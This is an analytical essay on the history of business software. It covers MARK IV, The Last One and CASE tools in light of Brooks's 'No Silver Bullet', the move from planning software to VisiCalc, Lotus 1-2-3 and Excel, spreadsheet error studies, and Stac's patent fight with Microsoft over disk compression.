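A free program can cost more than a paid one if it takes more work to use. If the report that cost $300 with MARK IV cost $1,000 with GIS, MARK IV would save the customer $700 per report and recover its $30,000 licence fee by the 43rd. A company that produced hundreds of reports had good reason to pay for it. Being free was not enough for GIS to win, though free products did win in some later categories, including tools for software developers.

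Bauer welcomed IBM's separate pricing because customers could now compare its software with that of other vendors. He predicted that spending on purchased software would grow from $700 million in 1970 to $7 billion by 1980 and overtake spending on software that companies developed for themselves. At the time, American industry was spending about $4 billion a year on custom and in-house software, at least six times as much as on purchased software. Separate pricing had less effect at first than he had hoped, partly because of a recession in 1970 and 1971.

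### What overtook MARK IV

MARK IV processed data in batches, so users submitted requests and waited for the computer to run them together. In the 1970s companies increasingly wanted online systems, which let someone at a terminal enter a transaction or question and get an immediate response. Postley had foreseen this in 1969 and planned an online version for 1971, but the recession used up the money. He then gave priority to ready-made accounting programs that ran on MARK IV, and most of these failed.

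When demand for online systems took off in 1976 and 1977, Informatics had no suitable product of its own. It bought two products from other firms and did not announce MARK V, its online successor to MARK IV, until 1981. Another new product, Answer/DB, let users ask questions from a terminal and used MARK IV in the background to retrieve the data, so MARK IV became a component of one of its successors, much as the assembler had become part of the compiler.

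A direct descendant, VISION:Builder, still exists. Broadcom, its current owner, lists it as compatible with IBM's z17 mainframe on a page updated in February 2026. Broadcom's *CA VISION:Builder, CA VISION:Two Release and Support Lifecycle Dates* (2019) dates the latest release to January 2005 and lists no end date for it. This shows continuing support, though not necessarily new customers. Broadcom's *Locate VISION:Builder or VISION:Two* advises customers who don't know whether they still use the product to search their systems for a program called "MARKIV".

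MARK IV replaced custom-written programs for many routine reports, because its users no longer needed a new COBOL program each time. It did not replace custom business software as a whole. In 1969, Postley predicted that packages and other software products would handle most data processing within five years. But even Informatics, in its own plan for 1974 to 1978, assumed that MARK IV would win only 6% of its potential market by value.

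Commercial spending on contract programming was expected to grow from $1.2 billion in 1977 to $2.2 billion in 1982. American consumer prices rose by about 60% over those years, so real growth would have been only about 15%. The estimate also leaves out programs that companies wrote for themselves, so it can't show whether total custom programming rose.

The figures for Informatics are clearer. Its commercial custom work grew from $11 million in 1975 to $34 million in 1982, well ahead of inflation, partly because it had bought a large programming firm in 1975. In 1981 its professional services business, which also worked for governments, overtook MARK IV as the company's main source of profit.

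## The Last One and CASE tools, which promised to end programming

MARK IV sold well as a program generator for one kind of work, producing reports from large files. In 1981 a small company in Somerset, England, made a much broader claim for its new generator, The Last One. The company chose the name because supposedly nobody would have to write another program, and it said in its advertisements that readers would never need to buy another one either.

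David James, who created The Last One, had bought a Wang computer in 1974 to help run one of his businesses. A program he bought with it didn't quite do what he needed, and Wang quoted a high price for changing it. Scotty Bambury, the tyre dealer who financed The Last One, had received similar quotes from another manufacturer. Both men wanted programs that closely fitted a business and that its owner could change cheaply.

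### From menu choices to BASIC

Tebbutt (1981) visited the two men for Personal Computer World, the magazine he edited, and described in *The Last One* how the program worked. The user first defined the data files, giving each field a name, size and content type, then built a flowchart one line at a time by choosing steps from menus. After each choice, the program prompted the user for any missing details. The table shows an invented example, with the kind of BASIC code the program might have produced.

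| Menu choice | Details the user supplies | BASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Input from console | Product number and quantity | `100 INPUT N, Q` |
| Search file | Look for the product number | `110 GOSUB 900` |
| Calculate | Quantity times price, plus 15% tax | `120 T = Q * P * 1.15` |
| Ask user | "Another order?" | `130 INPUT "ANOTHER ORDER"; A$` |
| Branch | If "yes", go back to the first step | `140 IF A$ = "YES" THEN 100` |

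Line 110 runs a separate routine that finds the product and sets P to its price. The user doesn't need to know BASIC, but still has to work out that the search comes before the calculation and that the program should return to the start for another order.

When the flowchart was complete, the program checked it for gaps and prompted the user for any missing information. It then wrote two versions of the code, one that followed the user's structure and one rearranged for efficiency. It tested both and saved the better one. If the user later changed the layout of a file, it rewrote every program that used the file.

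James reached this design on his seventh attempt. The conference paper *Development of The Last One* (Tebbutt, April 1981) reports that the first six versions set options in ready-made modules and joined them together. Version seven, from September 1980, generated the BASIC code itself.

Most of the programs that Tebbutt saw were between 100 and 200 lines long. The Last One produced each in five or six minutes, and he found no bugs in them. But those times didn't include thinking out the design and keying it in, and he didn't report how long that took. He also didn't give a programmer the same task for comparison. The computer had a 23-megabyte hard disk, and he expected The Last One to run more slowly on machines with only floppy disks or cassettes. He meant it as praise when he observed that if a generated program did the wrong thing, the fault would be in the user's design, but this also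 meant that users still had to do the design work.

The Last One best suited people who already designed systems for a living. Tebbutt thought they could use it profitably within a couple of hours, while others would have to learn a more disciplined way of working. Users could build straightforward business programs, such as ones that recorded orders and updated customer accounts. Generators of this type were little help with games or word processors, which don't consist of the same few operations on files. Tebbutt did not expect mass unemployment among programmers, because he thought easier programming would persuade many more people to buy computers and so create more jobs than it destroyed.

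The British government's Department of Industry paid James to adapt version nine to a popular microcomputer. By November, Practical Computing (1981) was testing a rival generator, Genasys, in the same issue as news of IBM's first personal computer. There is little evidence of what happened to the product after that. *The last one* (1999), a short note in the journal Work Study, asked whether anyone remembered it, said it was no longer around, and blamed exaggerated marketing. It is unclear how many copies of The Last One were sold or when sales stopped, so its history alone can't explain why program generators fell short.

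### Martin's forecast

Much larger companies were making similar promises to corporate data-processing departments. In 1982 the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*. A blog post of the same name (Willison, 2025) quotes the book's preface. Martin argued that computers had become cheaper than people, and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work at least partly without them. He expected "nonprocedural" languages, in which users describe the result they want instead of the steps, to fill the gap. He also predicted that many programmers would resist. Martin had an interest in these predictions, since a firm that bore his name, James Martin Associates, sold one of the leading tools of the decade.

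Some evidence supported him. EDP Analyzer (1981), a newsletter for data-processing managers, described an "information centre" at IBM Canada where eleven analysts helped more than 800 users get their own answers from the computer. These users accounted for a quarter of the company's computer usage. Some of them used GIS, the IBM product that had competed with MARK IV. But the users' requests were mostly queries, financial plans and documents, which are much easier to produce than a payroll system that a whole company depends on.

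Martin was right that most computers would run without a programmer nearby. But users don't have to develop their own applications just because there are fewer programmers than computers, since a million computers can run copies of one program. Packaged software met much of the need that he expected the new languages to meet.

### What CASE tools promised and cost

The most ambitious tools of the 1980s were called CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools. *Reuse and Productivity in Computer-Aided Software Engineering* (1991) distinguishes "upper" CASE tools, for the early stages of a project, from "lower" ones, which helped with writing and testing code. Integrated CASE tools covered both.

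An analyst at an insurance company, for instance, might draw one box for customers, another for policies, and a line to show that a customer can hold several policies. The tool stored these facts in a central database called a repository, so other diagrams could use them. A code generator could then turn the finished specifications into much of the program, often in COBOL.

Suppliers of CASE tools claimed tenfold gains in productivity and programs with no errors, according to *The Benefits of CASE* (Jones, 1991), a report for clients of the British consultancy Butler Cox. Worldwide sales almost quadrupled between 1987 and 1990, to an estimated $750 million, and customers could choose from over 1,000 products.

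Jones also reproduced an American budget for a department of 200 developers. It came to $3.75 million at the start and about $545,000 a year afterwards, an average of roughly $6,500 per developer per year over five years. More than half of the initial sum was for workstations, because the developers didn't yet have suitable computers on their desks.

Developers were expensive too. The same budget allowed $50,000 a year for each member of the team that would support the tools. If an ordinary developer cost the same, the tools added 13% to the cost of employing one, so a 13% rise in output would have paid for them. That is far less than the advertised tenfold gain.

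### How many of the tools people used

The lowest adoption figures appear in Kemerer (1992), *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*. A year after their introduction, 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used but not to capacity. Kemerer attributed these figures to "one study" and gave neither its sample nor its method, so they are weak support for any exact claim about how many tools went unused.

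He cited other surveys that also found limited use. In one, only 24% of 63 leading organisations used CASE at all. In another, of more than 200 leading organisations, fewer than a quarter of staff used the tools for analysis and design.

Jones reported much wider adoption. Of the 75 Butler Cox clients that answered his questionnaire, about 88% made some use of CASE. His definition was broad enough to include project-management software, and organisations that pay for advice on productivity are probably keener than most to try new tools. Even so, CASE supported only 27% of these clients' development work. In an American survey of 300 organisations, 80% used CASE, but only 10% of the work depended on it. Adoption rates varied between the surveys, but in all of them most development was done without CASE.

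Many organisations may have given up on the tools too early, so low use doesn't prove that the tools were useless. Kemerer quoted a forecast from the newsletter CASE Outlook that productivity would halve for six months, return to normal for the next six, and then rise to 30–50% above normal. On that forecast, a team would produce 25% less than usual in its first year. It would need another six to ten months to make up the lost work, so a manager who reviewed the tool after twelve months would see only a loss. But nobody had published measurements of this learning period. Other estimates of the time to return to normal ranged from six months to more than two years.

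Jones had better evidence on results because Butler Cox kept records of its clients' projects. He compared 320 projects that used CASE with 507 that did not. He measured output in function points, which count what a program does for its users rather than its lines of code.

| Tools used | Projects | Function points per month of work, compared with no CASE |
|---|---|---|
| All CASE tools | 320 | About 10% lower |
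| Analysis and design tools only | 8 | About 25% lower |
| Code generators | 30 | At least 55% higher |

Code generators were also associated with about 35% fewer errors per function point, though only 14 of those projects had recorded their errors. Teams weren't assigned tools at random and may have chosen generators for the jobs that suited them, as the Service Bureau's programmers may have done with FORTRAN. Eight projects are also too few to say much about design tools. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss CASE as a whole, because code generators seem to have helped even though design tools added work.

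Some customers reported far more. Yorkshire Water believed it had achieved a sixfold improvement by delivering three times as much function in half the planned time. It was comparing the project with a plan, which may have been too cautious, rather than with a similar project that used older methods.

### Brooks's argument

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's operating system for the System/360, gave a reason to expect modest gains from any such tool. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the work of making software into two parts. The essential part is deciding exactly what the program must do and how its data, rules and functions fit together. The accidental part, by which he meant the part incidental to the task, is expressing those decisions in a form a computer can run.

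In an invoicing program, someone has to decide what happens when a customer returns half of a discounted order after the tax rate has changed. That decision is essential work, and it is equally hard in BASIC, COBOL or a diagram. Remembering where BASIC requires a semicolon is accidental work.

If the accidental part takes up a share a of the total time, then a tool that eliminates all of it leaves a share of 1 − a. The job can therefore go faster by a factor of at most

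1/(1 − a)

Suppose a job takes 100 days and half of the work is accidental. A perfect code generator saves 50 days, so the job goes twice as fast. If 90 of the 100 days are accidental, the generator cuts the job to 10 days, making it ten times as fast.

| Accidental share (a) | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, because he did not believe that the accidental share was still as high as 90%. He accepted that it had once been very high. Most observers, he wrote, credited languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL with at least a fivefold gain, which would require an accidental share of at least 80% beforehand, but that gain could be made only once.

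Brooks also doubted that "automatic programming" would bring the next breakthrough. He cited the computer scientist David Parnas, who considered the term a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language, because users usually had to specify the method of solution and not just the problem. This was true of The Last One, whose menus offered steps such as "unconditional branch". Brooks allowed exceptions for jobs, such as sorting, that a few parameters can describe and that have well-known methods of solution. Producing reports with MARK IV was much like these jobs.

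### Testing the argument

The weak point is a, the accidental share, which Brooks never measured. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, Brooks (1995) called its value a question of fact and gave his opinion that it was about half or less. He noted that none of his critics had put it as high as nine tenths.

Jones's figures allow a rough check of Brooks's estimate. If code generators raised output by 55% by eliminating all of the accidental work, that work must have taken up about 35% of the time. If they only made it five times faster, the share was about 44%. Both results agree with the estimate, but they depend on 30 projects that may not have been typical. The software consultant Ed Yourdon, however, told Brooks that he saw people getting fivefold improvements from workstations and software tools, which would need an accidental share of at least 80%. Yourdon was giving an impression, though,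 and another consultant, Tom DeMarco, said he had seen no organisation achieve a tenfold gain from all the new techniques together.

A deeper problem is that the formula treats the essential work as fixed. Brooks himself thought that clients don't know what they want until they have tried a working version, and he recommended building quick prototypes for them to test. Prototypes are only practical when code is cheap to write and change. A tool that speeds up the accidental work can therefore shorten the essential work too, because people find their mistakes sooner. If it eliminates the accidental share a and also cuts the essential work by a fraction b, the speed-up becomes

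1/((1 − a)(1 − b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the job goes 3.3 times as fast instead of twice as fast. A tenfold gain would still require b = 0.8, so the tool would have to eliminate four fifths of the thinking as well as all of the coding.

The computer scientist David Harel raised a related objection in 1992, arguing that good diagrams improve engineers' thinking. Brooks largely agreed that diagrams help people think, but he maintained that no single diagram can capture a program, because its data, its sequence of steps and its connections have different shapes. Jones's results don't show much benefit from the diagrams in CASE tools. Projects that used CASE seem to have spent nearly 25% more effort on design. The extra effort might have produced systems that suited their users better, but Jones had no measure of that, and the clients he surveyed said quality had improved less than they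 expected.

### Why the tools fell short

Brooks's argument explains why the tools couldn't deliver a tenfold gain. But a tool that makes developers 55% more productive is well worth having, so there must be other reasons why people stopped using these tools and abandoned the projects.

CASE tools were rigid. They had few links to the languages and programs that organisations already used, so they were often suitable only for new systems. Dun & Bradstreet, a large software supplier at the time, spent a year evaluating more than 100 CASE products and found none robust enough for its future packages. One of its main complaints was that the tools didn't work consistently across different types of computer. An organisation that adopted CASE also had to keep its repository up to date for as long as it used the resulting programs.

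Cost mattered mainly when the tools failed to save work. At 13% of a developer's cost, a good code generator would easily have paid for itself, but a design tool that reduced output would not have been worth buying at any price. Learning to use the tools was probably a larger obstacle than the licence fee. One company Jones described invested about £300,000 over eighteen months in IEF, the tool from James Martin Associates, and then stopped generating programs with it. The company's development manager had no complaint about the tool, but said the company had underestimated the costs, disruption, and need for training.

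Many CASE products were designed for IBM mainframes and lost much of their appeal in the 1990s, as companies moved new projects to networks of personal computers and then to the web. But the disappointing results of CASE were on record by 1991, so this change can only have finished off tools that were already in trouble. Dependence on old machines may have hurt The Last One sooner, because the IBM PC soon displaced many of the machines for which James had planned versions.

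Small businesses also had a better alternative in packaged software. Brooks pointed out that the buyer of a $2 million computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a customised payroll program, while the buyer of a $50,000 office machine in the 1980s could not. Such buyers adapted their procedures to a package instead. The Last One offered them a program closely fitted to their needs at a low price, but they had to design it themselves, and many evidently preferred a ready-made one. Spreadsheets took over many of the remaining small jobs.

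Parts of the idea survived in other products. Microsoft's Visual Basic, released in 1991, let programmers draw a window and its buttons on the screen instead of describing them in code, and many database programs can still create tables from a diagram. Low-code and no-code platforms, which let people build applications from forms and ready-made parts, revived the wider promise. Slashdot's *Will Low-Code and No-Code Platforms Revolutionize Programming?* presented that promise as an open question in 2020, almost forty years after Martin's book.

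### Tools that help to settle requirements

James hoped that a future version of The Last One would question users about their needs and then design the files and programs itself. A tool that did this would reduce essential work, so the limit of 1/(1 − a) would no longer apply.

The limit would instead be the time people need to try the program, notice what is wrong and settle their disagreements about what it should do. If that took 20 days of a 100-day job, even a tool that did everything else instantly could make the job only five times faster. Measurements of AI-assisted programming can now show how much of this work remains.

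Of the other causes, rigidity would be a problem again if the tool worked only with its own repository, but much less so if it could read and change an organisation's existing code. That ability would also make it less dependent on one type of machine. A learning period would remain likely, and managers could still give up before the benefits arrived. The design tools of the 1980s, which were also supposed to help with requirements, are a warning. They gave analysts a place to record what users wanted, but users often couldn't tell whether the record was right until they saw a working program.

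## Spreadsheets and the planning software before them

Many of the small jobs David James designed The Last One for went to spreadsheets instead. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Spreadsheets took work from planning packages and small custom programs, which were a different kind of product. They also replaced one another, as Lotus 1-2-3 displaced VisiCalc and Microsoft Excel then displaced 1-2-3.

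### How managers planned before 1979

Most managers worked out their budgets on ruled paper. If the sales forecast for March changed, someone had to erase and recalculate every figure that depended on it.

A large organisation could use a computer, but changing its programs was slow. According to OSnews, managers at Bell Canada in the late 1960s budgeted with a mainframe program that programmers might take months to change. Two engineers there, Rene Pardo and Remy Landau, wrote LANPAR, which let managers lay out their own budget forms ten years before VisiCalc. Other companies wrote financial models in FORTRAN. INPUT's *Financial Management and Planning Services and Software Markets* (1979), a market research report, called such models hard to understand and harder to revise, sometimes even for the people who wrote them.

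Planning languages were easier. The user described the business in statements such as

`REVENUE = UNITS * UNIT_PRICE`

and the computer worked out the results for each month or year. IBM told readers of its brochure for one such product, PLANCODE, that they had to follow only a few rules, such as joining the words of a name with an underscore. Most customers rented these languages by time-sharing, which meant connecting a terminal to a vendor's mainframe and paying for the computer time. Crandall (2009), who ran the time-sharing company Comshare, recalled that the results came out as numbers and text on Teletype paper.

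INPUT estimated that customers spent $185 million on planning systems in 1978: $140 million on time-sharing, $30 million on packages for their own computers, and the rest on consulting. The time-sharing customers it interviewed spent an average of $33,000 a year. Packages cost between $12,000 and $42,000, and the most expensive, IFPS, had about 350 users by its vendor's estimate. The largest user count was 2,500, for a product of the Service Bureau Company, successor to the firm whose records had shown FORTRAN's savings.

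INPUT expected spending to triple by 1983 and customers who left time-sharing to move mostly to minicomputers. Users told it that price mattered little. INPUT took this as a sign of "a good deal of price elasticity", but buyers who don't care about price have low elasticity. It had also interviewed people who already used planning systems, so it learned little about managers who might buy one if the price fell by 99%.

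### What VisiCalc changed

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells that can each hold a label, a number or a formula. The table shows an invented forecast with three cells.

| Cell | What the user types | Value shown | Value after the user changes A1 to 1200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (units sold) | `1000` | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| A2 (price) | `5` | 5 | 5 |
| A3 (revenue) | `+A1*A2` | 5,000 | 6,000 |

The user changes only A1, and VisiCalc immediately recalculates A3 and any other cells that depend on revenue. A manager could try ten prices in a minute this way. A planning language could do the same arithmetic, but the user had to change the model or its data, run it again and read a new report.

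VisiCalc was cruder than its older rivals in other ways. The best planning languages put equations in the right order automatically and could solve simultaneous equations. VisiCalc recalculated the grid row by row or column by column, so a total near the top could show an out-of-date figure until the user recalculated again.

VisiCalc on a personal computer was also far cheaper than time-sharing. A dealer advertising in Creative Computing (1981) offered an Apple II with enough memory for VisiCalc for $1,169 and a disk drive for $505. VisiCalc's list price in 1982 was $250. The total, before a screen and printer, was $1,924, about what the average time-sharing customer paid in three weeks. In the same issue of Creative Computing, VisiCalc's publisher advertised that a California company was replacing most of its time-sharing with VisiCalc and would save at least $30,000 in the first year.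 The publisher chose the example and did not name the company, but the saving is plausible given what INPUT's customers were paying.

### What happened to the older planning products

Planning vendors did not lose their market immediately. The table gives estimates, in millions of dollars, from INPUT's *U.S. Information Services Markets, 1983-1988* (1983). They cover a broader range of products than the 1978 figures, so the two sets don't form a series.

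| Planning and analysis products | 1982 | 1983 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | 333 | 386 | 16% |
| Packages for mainframes and minicomputers | 268 | 378 | 41% |
| Packages for personal computers | 102 | 184 | 80% |

Four years after VisiCalc appeared, customers were still spending about four times as much on the older products as on those for personal computers, and spending on all three kinds of product was growing. But revenue understates the change in use, because one customer's $33,000 time-sharing bill would have bought 132 copies of VisiCalc at list price.

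INPUT's *Successful RCS Strategies for the Mid-1980s* (1984) found that by June 1984 personal computers were already reducing time-sharing revenue from the customers who installed them, and that financial modelling, budgeting and graphics were among the applications hit hardest. This is compatible with the growth in 1983, because vendors could lose work from old customers while winning new ones. Some of the lost work went to programs other than spreadsheets. The vendors of IFPS and of Comshare's System W, for example, sold personal-computer versions of their planning software.

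For departmental budgets, spreadsheets replaced the earlier planning software as a category. A better time-sharing service could hardly have won back a manager who now had the model on her own desk and paid nothing to run it again. Planning for a whole corporation involved large files and many departments, and specialised products for it survived. Spreadsheets also replaced small custom programs, but sales figures don't show that decline.

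### From VisiCalc to Lotus 1-2-3

VisiCalc sold about 700,000 copies in six years, but was itself quickly replaced by Lotus 1-2-3. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Major Markets*, a chapter of their book on competition in software, dates the launch of 1-2-3 to January 1983, at $495. By October it was outselling VisiCalc, which cost about half as much. Lotus took in $53 million that year. In 1985 the company bought VisiCalc, withdrew it from sale and offered its users upgrades to 1-2-3.

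Lotus designed 1-2-3 for the IBM PC, which had more memory than the Apple II. 1-2-3 was faster than VisiCalc, drew charts and worked out the correct order of calculation. Most of its future customers also had no existing spreadsheets to convert. INPUT counted 4 million personal computers installed in 1983 and forecast 35 million for 1988, so most people who would use a spreadsheet in 1988 had probably never learned VisiCalc.

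Excel had a harder task. Microsoft released it for Apple's Macintosh in 1985 and for the PC in late 1987. By then, 1-2-3 had been the leading spreadsheet for about four years, and companies had large collections of 1-2-3 files. Many of these files contained macros (small programs inside a spreadsheet that carry out repetitive tasks), which customers would have to rewrite if they switched to a spreadsheet that couldn't run them.

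### When a better product is not enough

Files, macros and skills all create switching costs. Network effects can also keep users from switching. Liebowitz and Margolis use the term for products that become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Their example is a fax machine, which is almost worthless if nobody else has one. Spreadsheet users benefit from being able to exchange files and ask colleagues for help.

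A user gains by changing programs only if

G > S + N

where G is the value of the new program's better quality, S is the cost of converting files and learning new skills, and N is the net loss from no longer sharing easily with people who use the old program.

Suppose G is $600, S is $350, and sharing files with all colleagues is worth $500. If a fraction x of them have already switched, a user who also switches gives up $500(1 − x) and gains $500x, so N is $500(1 − 2x).

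| Colleagues who have changed | N | S + N | Best choice for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $400 | $750 | Stay |
| 25% | $250 | $600 | Either |
| 40% | $100 | $450 | Change |
| 60% | –$100 | $250 | Change |

Once more than a quarter have switched, each further switch makes the next more attractive, and the new program takes over. Economists call this tipping. Below a quarter, nobody wants to switch, even though everyone would be $250 better off if they all moved together. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for this kind of lock-in in 1985, arguing that typists had stayed with the QWERTY keyboard because of its early lead rather than its merits.

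### Did lock-in protect Lotus?

Liebowitz and Margolis reject David's account, and they used spreadsheets to test the theory. They collected magazine reviews to measure quality independently of sales. Over about ten years, 1-2-3 won only one of the comparisons they counted, while Excel won the most and Borland's Quattro won a fair number. Price can't explain Excel's success, because Microsoft and Lotus both charged about $500 and received similar average prices until 1996, when Lotus began to undercut Microsoft significantly. Excel was already ahead by then, having passed 1-2-3 in a poll of PC World readers by 1992.

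The reviews are an imperfect measure because reviewers tended to have powerful computers. Excel needed one because it ran under Windows and drew everything as graphics, so an ordinary user with a slow PC had good reason to wait. In September 1988, Personal Computing gave Excel 1.3 for speed, against about 7 for its rivals, but still ranked it first for practicality.

Sales followed quality about five years later. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that users expected Lotus to catch up with its next release, and stopped expecting this only after two disappointing generations of 1-2-3. Lotus made its position worse by being slow to produce a Windows version, backing the OS/2 operating system, which failed in the market, and introducing Improv, its most original spreadsheet, on an expensive computer that few people owned.

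They also looked for tipping. If network effects were strong, Excel's share should have risen slowly at first and then shot up, but it rose fairly steadily while Lotus's share fell. Quattro's record also counts against strong lock-in. Quattro was more compatible with 1-2-3 than Excel was, and Lotus's lead over Quattro in units sold shrank from about 7 to 1 in 1988 to 2 to 1 in 1995, but Excel overtook both.

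There is good evidence on the other side. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer's *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software* (1996) analysed spreadsheet prices from 1987 to 1992, controlling for the products' features. A product with 1% more existing users had a price 0.75% higher, and products that used Lotus's menus cost an average of 46% more. Mayo and Young's *Product Strategies for Packaged Software* (1993) also found strong network effects and a premium for the Lotus name. A product may have had more users partly because of qualities that the analysis missed, so the 0.75% figure may be too high. But buyers evidently paid for compatibility, and Lotus sued to stop rivals from offering it, forcing Borland to remove a feature that ran 1-2-3 macros. Borland won the case in 1996, too late to help its spreadsheet, Quattro.

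These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. A 46% premium accounts for about $156 of a $495 program's price, enough to protect a slightly inferior product but not one that keeps falling behind. The steady rise in Excel's share is also weaker evidence against network effects than Liebowitz and Margolis imply. The example above assumes that every user has the same costs, but real users' costs differ. A company that moves a whole department at once loses little internal sharing, so tipping in many separate offices could still produce a smooth rise in national share.

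Windows probably mattered more than either side's statistics can show. A 1-2-3 user who moved to Windows had to learn a new way of working even to stay with Lotus, so choosing Excel took less extra effort than before. Liebowitz and Margolis wonder whether Lotus would have lost its lead without Windows and office suites. Their data show that a large lead did not save a weaker product during a change of platform, but not what would have happened if DOS, the text-based system before Windows, had remained standard. Their publisher, the Independent Institute, presents the book as a warning against government intervention in high technology, an argument that needs a broader conclusion than their data support.

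Both changes of leader among spreadsheets were successions, in which one spreadsheet took over from another. Customers benefited from the competition. Mayo and Young estimated that prices, adjusted for quality and inflation, fell by 10.4% a year between 1985 and 1992, or just over half in total. By 1997 vendors received about $50 for a typical copy, over 80% less than in 1988, though much of that fall reflects the sale of spreadsheets in office suites.

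### Customers who write their own software

A cell containing `+A1*A2` is a very small program. A manager who fills a sheet with such formulas has used a packaged product to make custom software, usually without thinking of it as programming. She sees a working version after every change, unlike users who had analysts record their requirements in CASE tools.

In 2005, Christopher Scaffidi, Mary Shaw and Brad Myers used US government surveys of computer use at work to estimate how many Americans would program in their jobs in 2012. They expected 90 million Americans to use computers at work, of whom more than 55 million would use spreadsheets or databases. More than 13 million would say that they programmed in their jobs, over four times the number of professional programmers, which would be under 3 million. The 55 million is an upper limit on people who program with spreadsheets and databases,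 because many only read or fill in sheets that others have made. The 13 million depends on what people call programming, and it may leave out managers who write formulas every day.

Most of these people had no training in testing, and their spreadsheets contain many errors. Raymond Panko at the University of Hawaii studied the problem using three kinds of evidence.

In one experiment, he and Ralph Sprague asked students to build a spreadsheet from a short description of a bid to build a wall. The task needed no specialist knowledge. About 35% of the undergraduates' spreadsheets were wrong, with errors in about 2% of cells. Business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience did better, but 24% of theirs were still wrong.

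A second experiment measured how well people find errors. Sixty students inspected a spreadsheet in which Panko had planted eight errors. They found 63% of them when working alone and 83% when working in groups of three.

Panko also compiled other people's audits of spreadsheets in real use, which found errors in 88% of the 113 spreadsheets examined since 1995. The audits are closer to practice than the experiments, but the spreadsheets were not a random sample, and some auditors counted only serious errors while others counted every one. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate of how often spreadsheets mislead the people who use them.

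A low error rate per cell still leads to many faulty spreadsheets. If each formula has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among n formulas is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Formulas (n) | p = 1% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% |
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A user who copies a faulty formula down a column repeats one mistake many times, so errors are not really independent, and the table overstates the risk for sheets made mostly of copied formulas. Panko noted that professional programmers make mistakes at similar rates. But programmers spend much of a project looking for their mistakes, while few people who write spreadsheets test them systematically.

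### Why companies still bought dedicated applications

Companies kept buying other business applications even though spreadsheets let them write their own software easily. Many jobs, such as keeping customer lists, tracking stock and working out the payroll, began in a spreadsheet, but companies often bought a dedicated program as the work grew.

Errors were one reason, and sharing was another. Suppose two clerks at a wholesaler each keep a copy of the stock list. Both could sell the last pump in the warehouse, even if neither copy contains a wrong formula. A stock-control program avoids this by keeping one record and updating it before the second clerk can sell the same pump. It can also record who changed what and stop clerks from altering prices.

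Packages were also easier to maintain. When payroll tax rules change, a vendor can update its program once for all its customers, while a company with its own spreadsheet has to find every affected formula. If the person who built the spreadsheet has left, their successor faces the same trouble that INPUT described with FORTRAN models in 1979. These problems are also relevant to the programs that customers now build for themselves with AI tools.

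Business software vendors learned to sell alongside spreadsheets. In 1983 Informatics, the company behind MARK IV, agreed to develop links between its mainframe systems and VisiCalc, and the accounting software firm McCormack & Dodge did the same with 1-2-3. A company could then keep its official records in a dedicated system and copy figures into a spreadsheet for analysis.

The planning system TM1 went further by using a spreadsheet as its front end. According to Cubewise's *The official history*, its inventor saw VisiCalc and decided that a spreadsheet was the ideal way to use the planning database he had in mind. Users could work in a familiar grid while the database held the shared figures. TM1 is now part of IBM's planning software, so the older category, planning software, survives partly by adopting the spreadsheet.

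Other tools that let users program have also replaced spreadsheets for some tasks. Hackaday's *A Brief History of the Spreadsheet* (2025) observes that many of the more demanding uses of spreadsheets in science and engineering have moved to Jupyter Notebooks, which combine text, charts and code in languages such as Python.

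## Disk compression and web browsers built into the operating system

Lotus lost its lead to a spreadsheet that cost about as much as its own. Other software companies in the 1990s had to compete with programs their customers already had, because Microsoft had added them to its operating system. Microsoft added disk compression in 1993 and began including a web browser in 1995, and both led to lawsuits.

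### Stacker and MS-DOS 6

Hard disks were small and expensive in the early 1990s. Stacker, a program from the Californian company Stac Electronics, compressed files as the computer stored them and expanded them when the user needed them. It replaced repeated sequences with short references to an earlier copy. If a file contains a 20-character company name 20 times, those copies take up 400 characters. If the file instead stores the name once and uses a three-character reference for each of the other 19 copies, they take up 77.

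Stacker was the most successful of many disk compression programs, according to The Independent's *Legal actions stack up*. The Roanoke Times' *Microsoft Guilty of Patent Violation* reported that Stacker more than doubled the data a disk could hold, and that Stac made most of its money from the program.

In 1992 Microsoft considered licensing Stacker for the next version of its operating system, MS-DOS, but the talks failed. The following year Stac's chairman, Gary Clow, told the magazine InfoWorld that Microsoft had demanded the program for free and threatened to use a competitor's product to put Stac out of business (Tedium, 2018). Clow was an interested party, but such a threat would have been credible because several companies sold compression programs and Microsoft needed only one. Microsoft built its version, DoubleSpace, with technology from a small firm called Vertisoft and included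 it in MS-DOS 6 in 1993 at no extra charge.

Stac had gone public at $12 a share, and the price fell to $3 after Microsoft announced the new feature, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Loses Patent Lawsuit, Must Pay Rival $120 Million*. Tech Monitor reported at the time of the verdict, in February 1994, that Stac's sales had nevertheless risen by 50% to $6.1 million in its fiscal first quarter, though it lost $1 million.

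That growth is weak evidence that DoubleSpace didn't hurt Stacker. The earlier quarter, with sales of about $4.1 million, probably came just before MS-DOS 6 was released, when customers may already have been waiting for it. The figures also cover all of Stac's products, not just Stacker. They still suggest that a free alternative didn't end Stac's sales within its first year.

Stac sued for patent infringement. Microsoft countersued because Stac had worked out how an undocumented feature of MS-DOS 6 loaded the compression software and had used that feature in Stacker 3.1. *LA Law*, a Dr. Dobb's article whose author was a paid consultant to Stac, reports that the jury awarded Stac $120 million, $10 million more than Stac had asked for. The jury found that Microsoft had infringed two patents, but not deliberately, and ordered Stac to pay $13.6 million for misappropriating a trade secret. The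 countersuit shows another weakness of selling a tool separately from the operating system, because Stacker needed access to the system and Stac's rival controlled that access.

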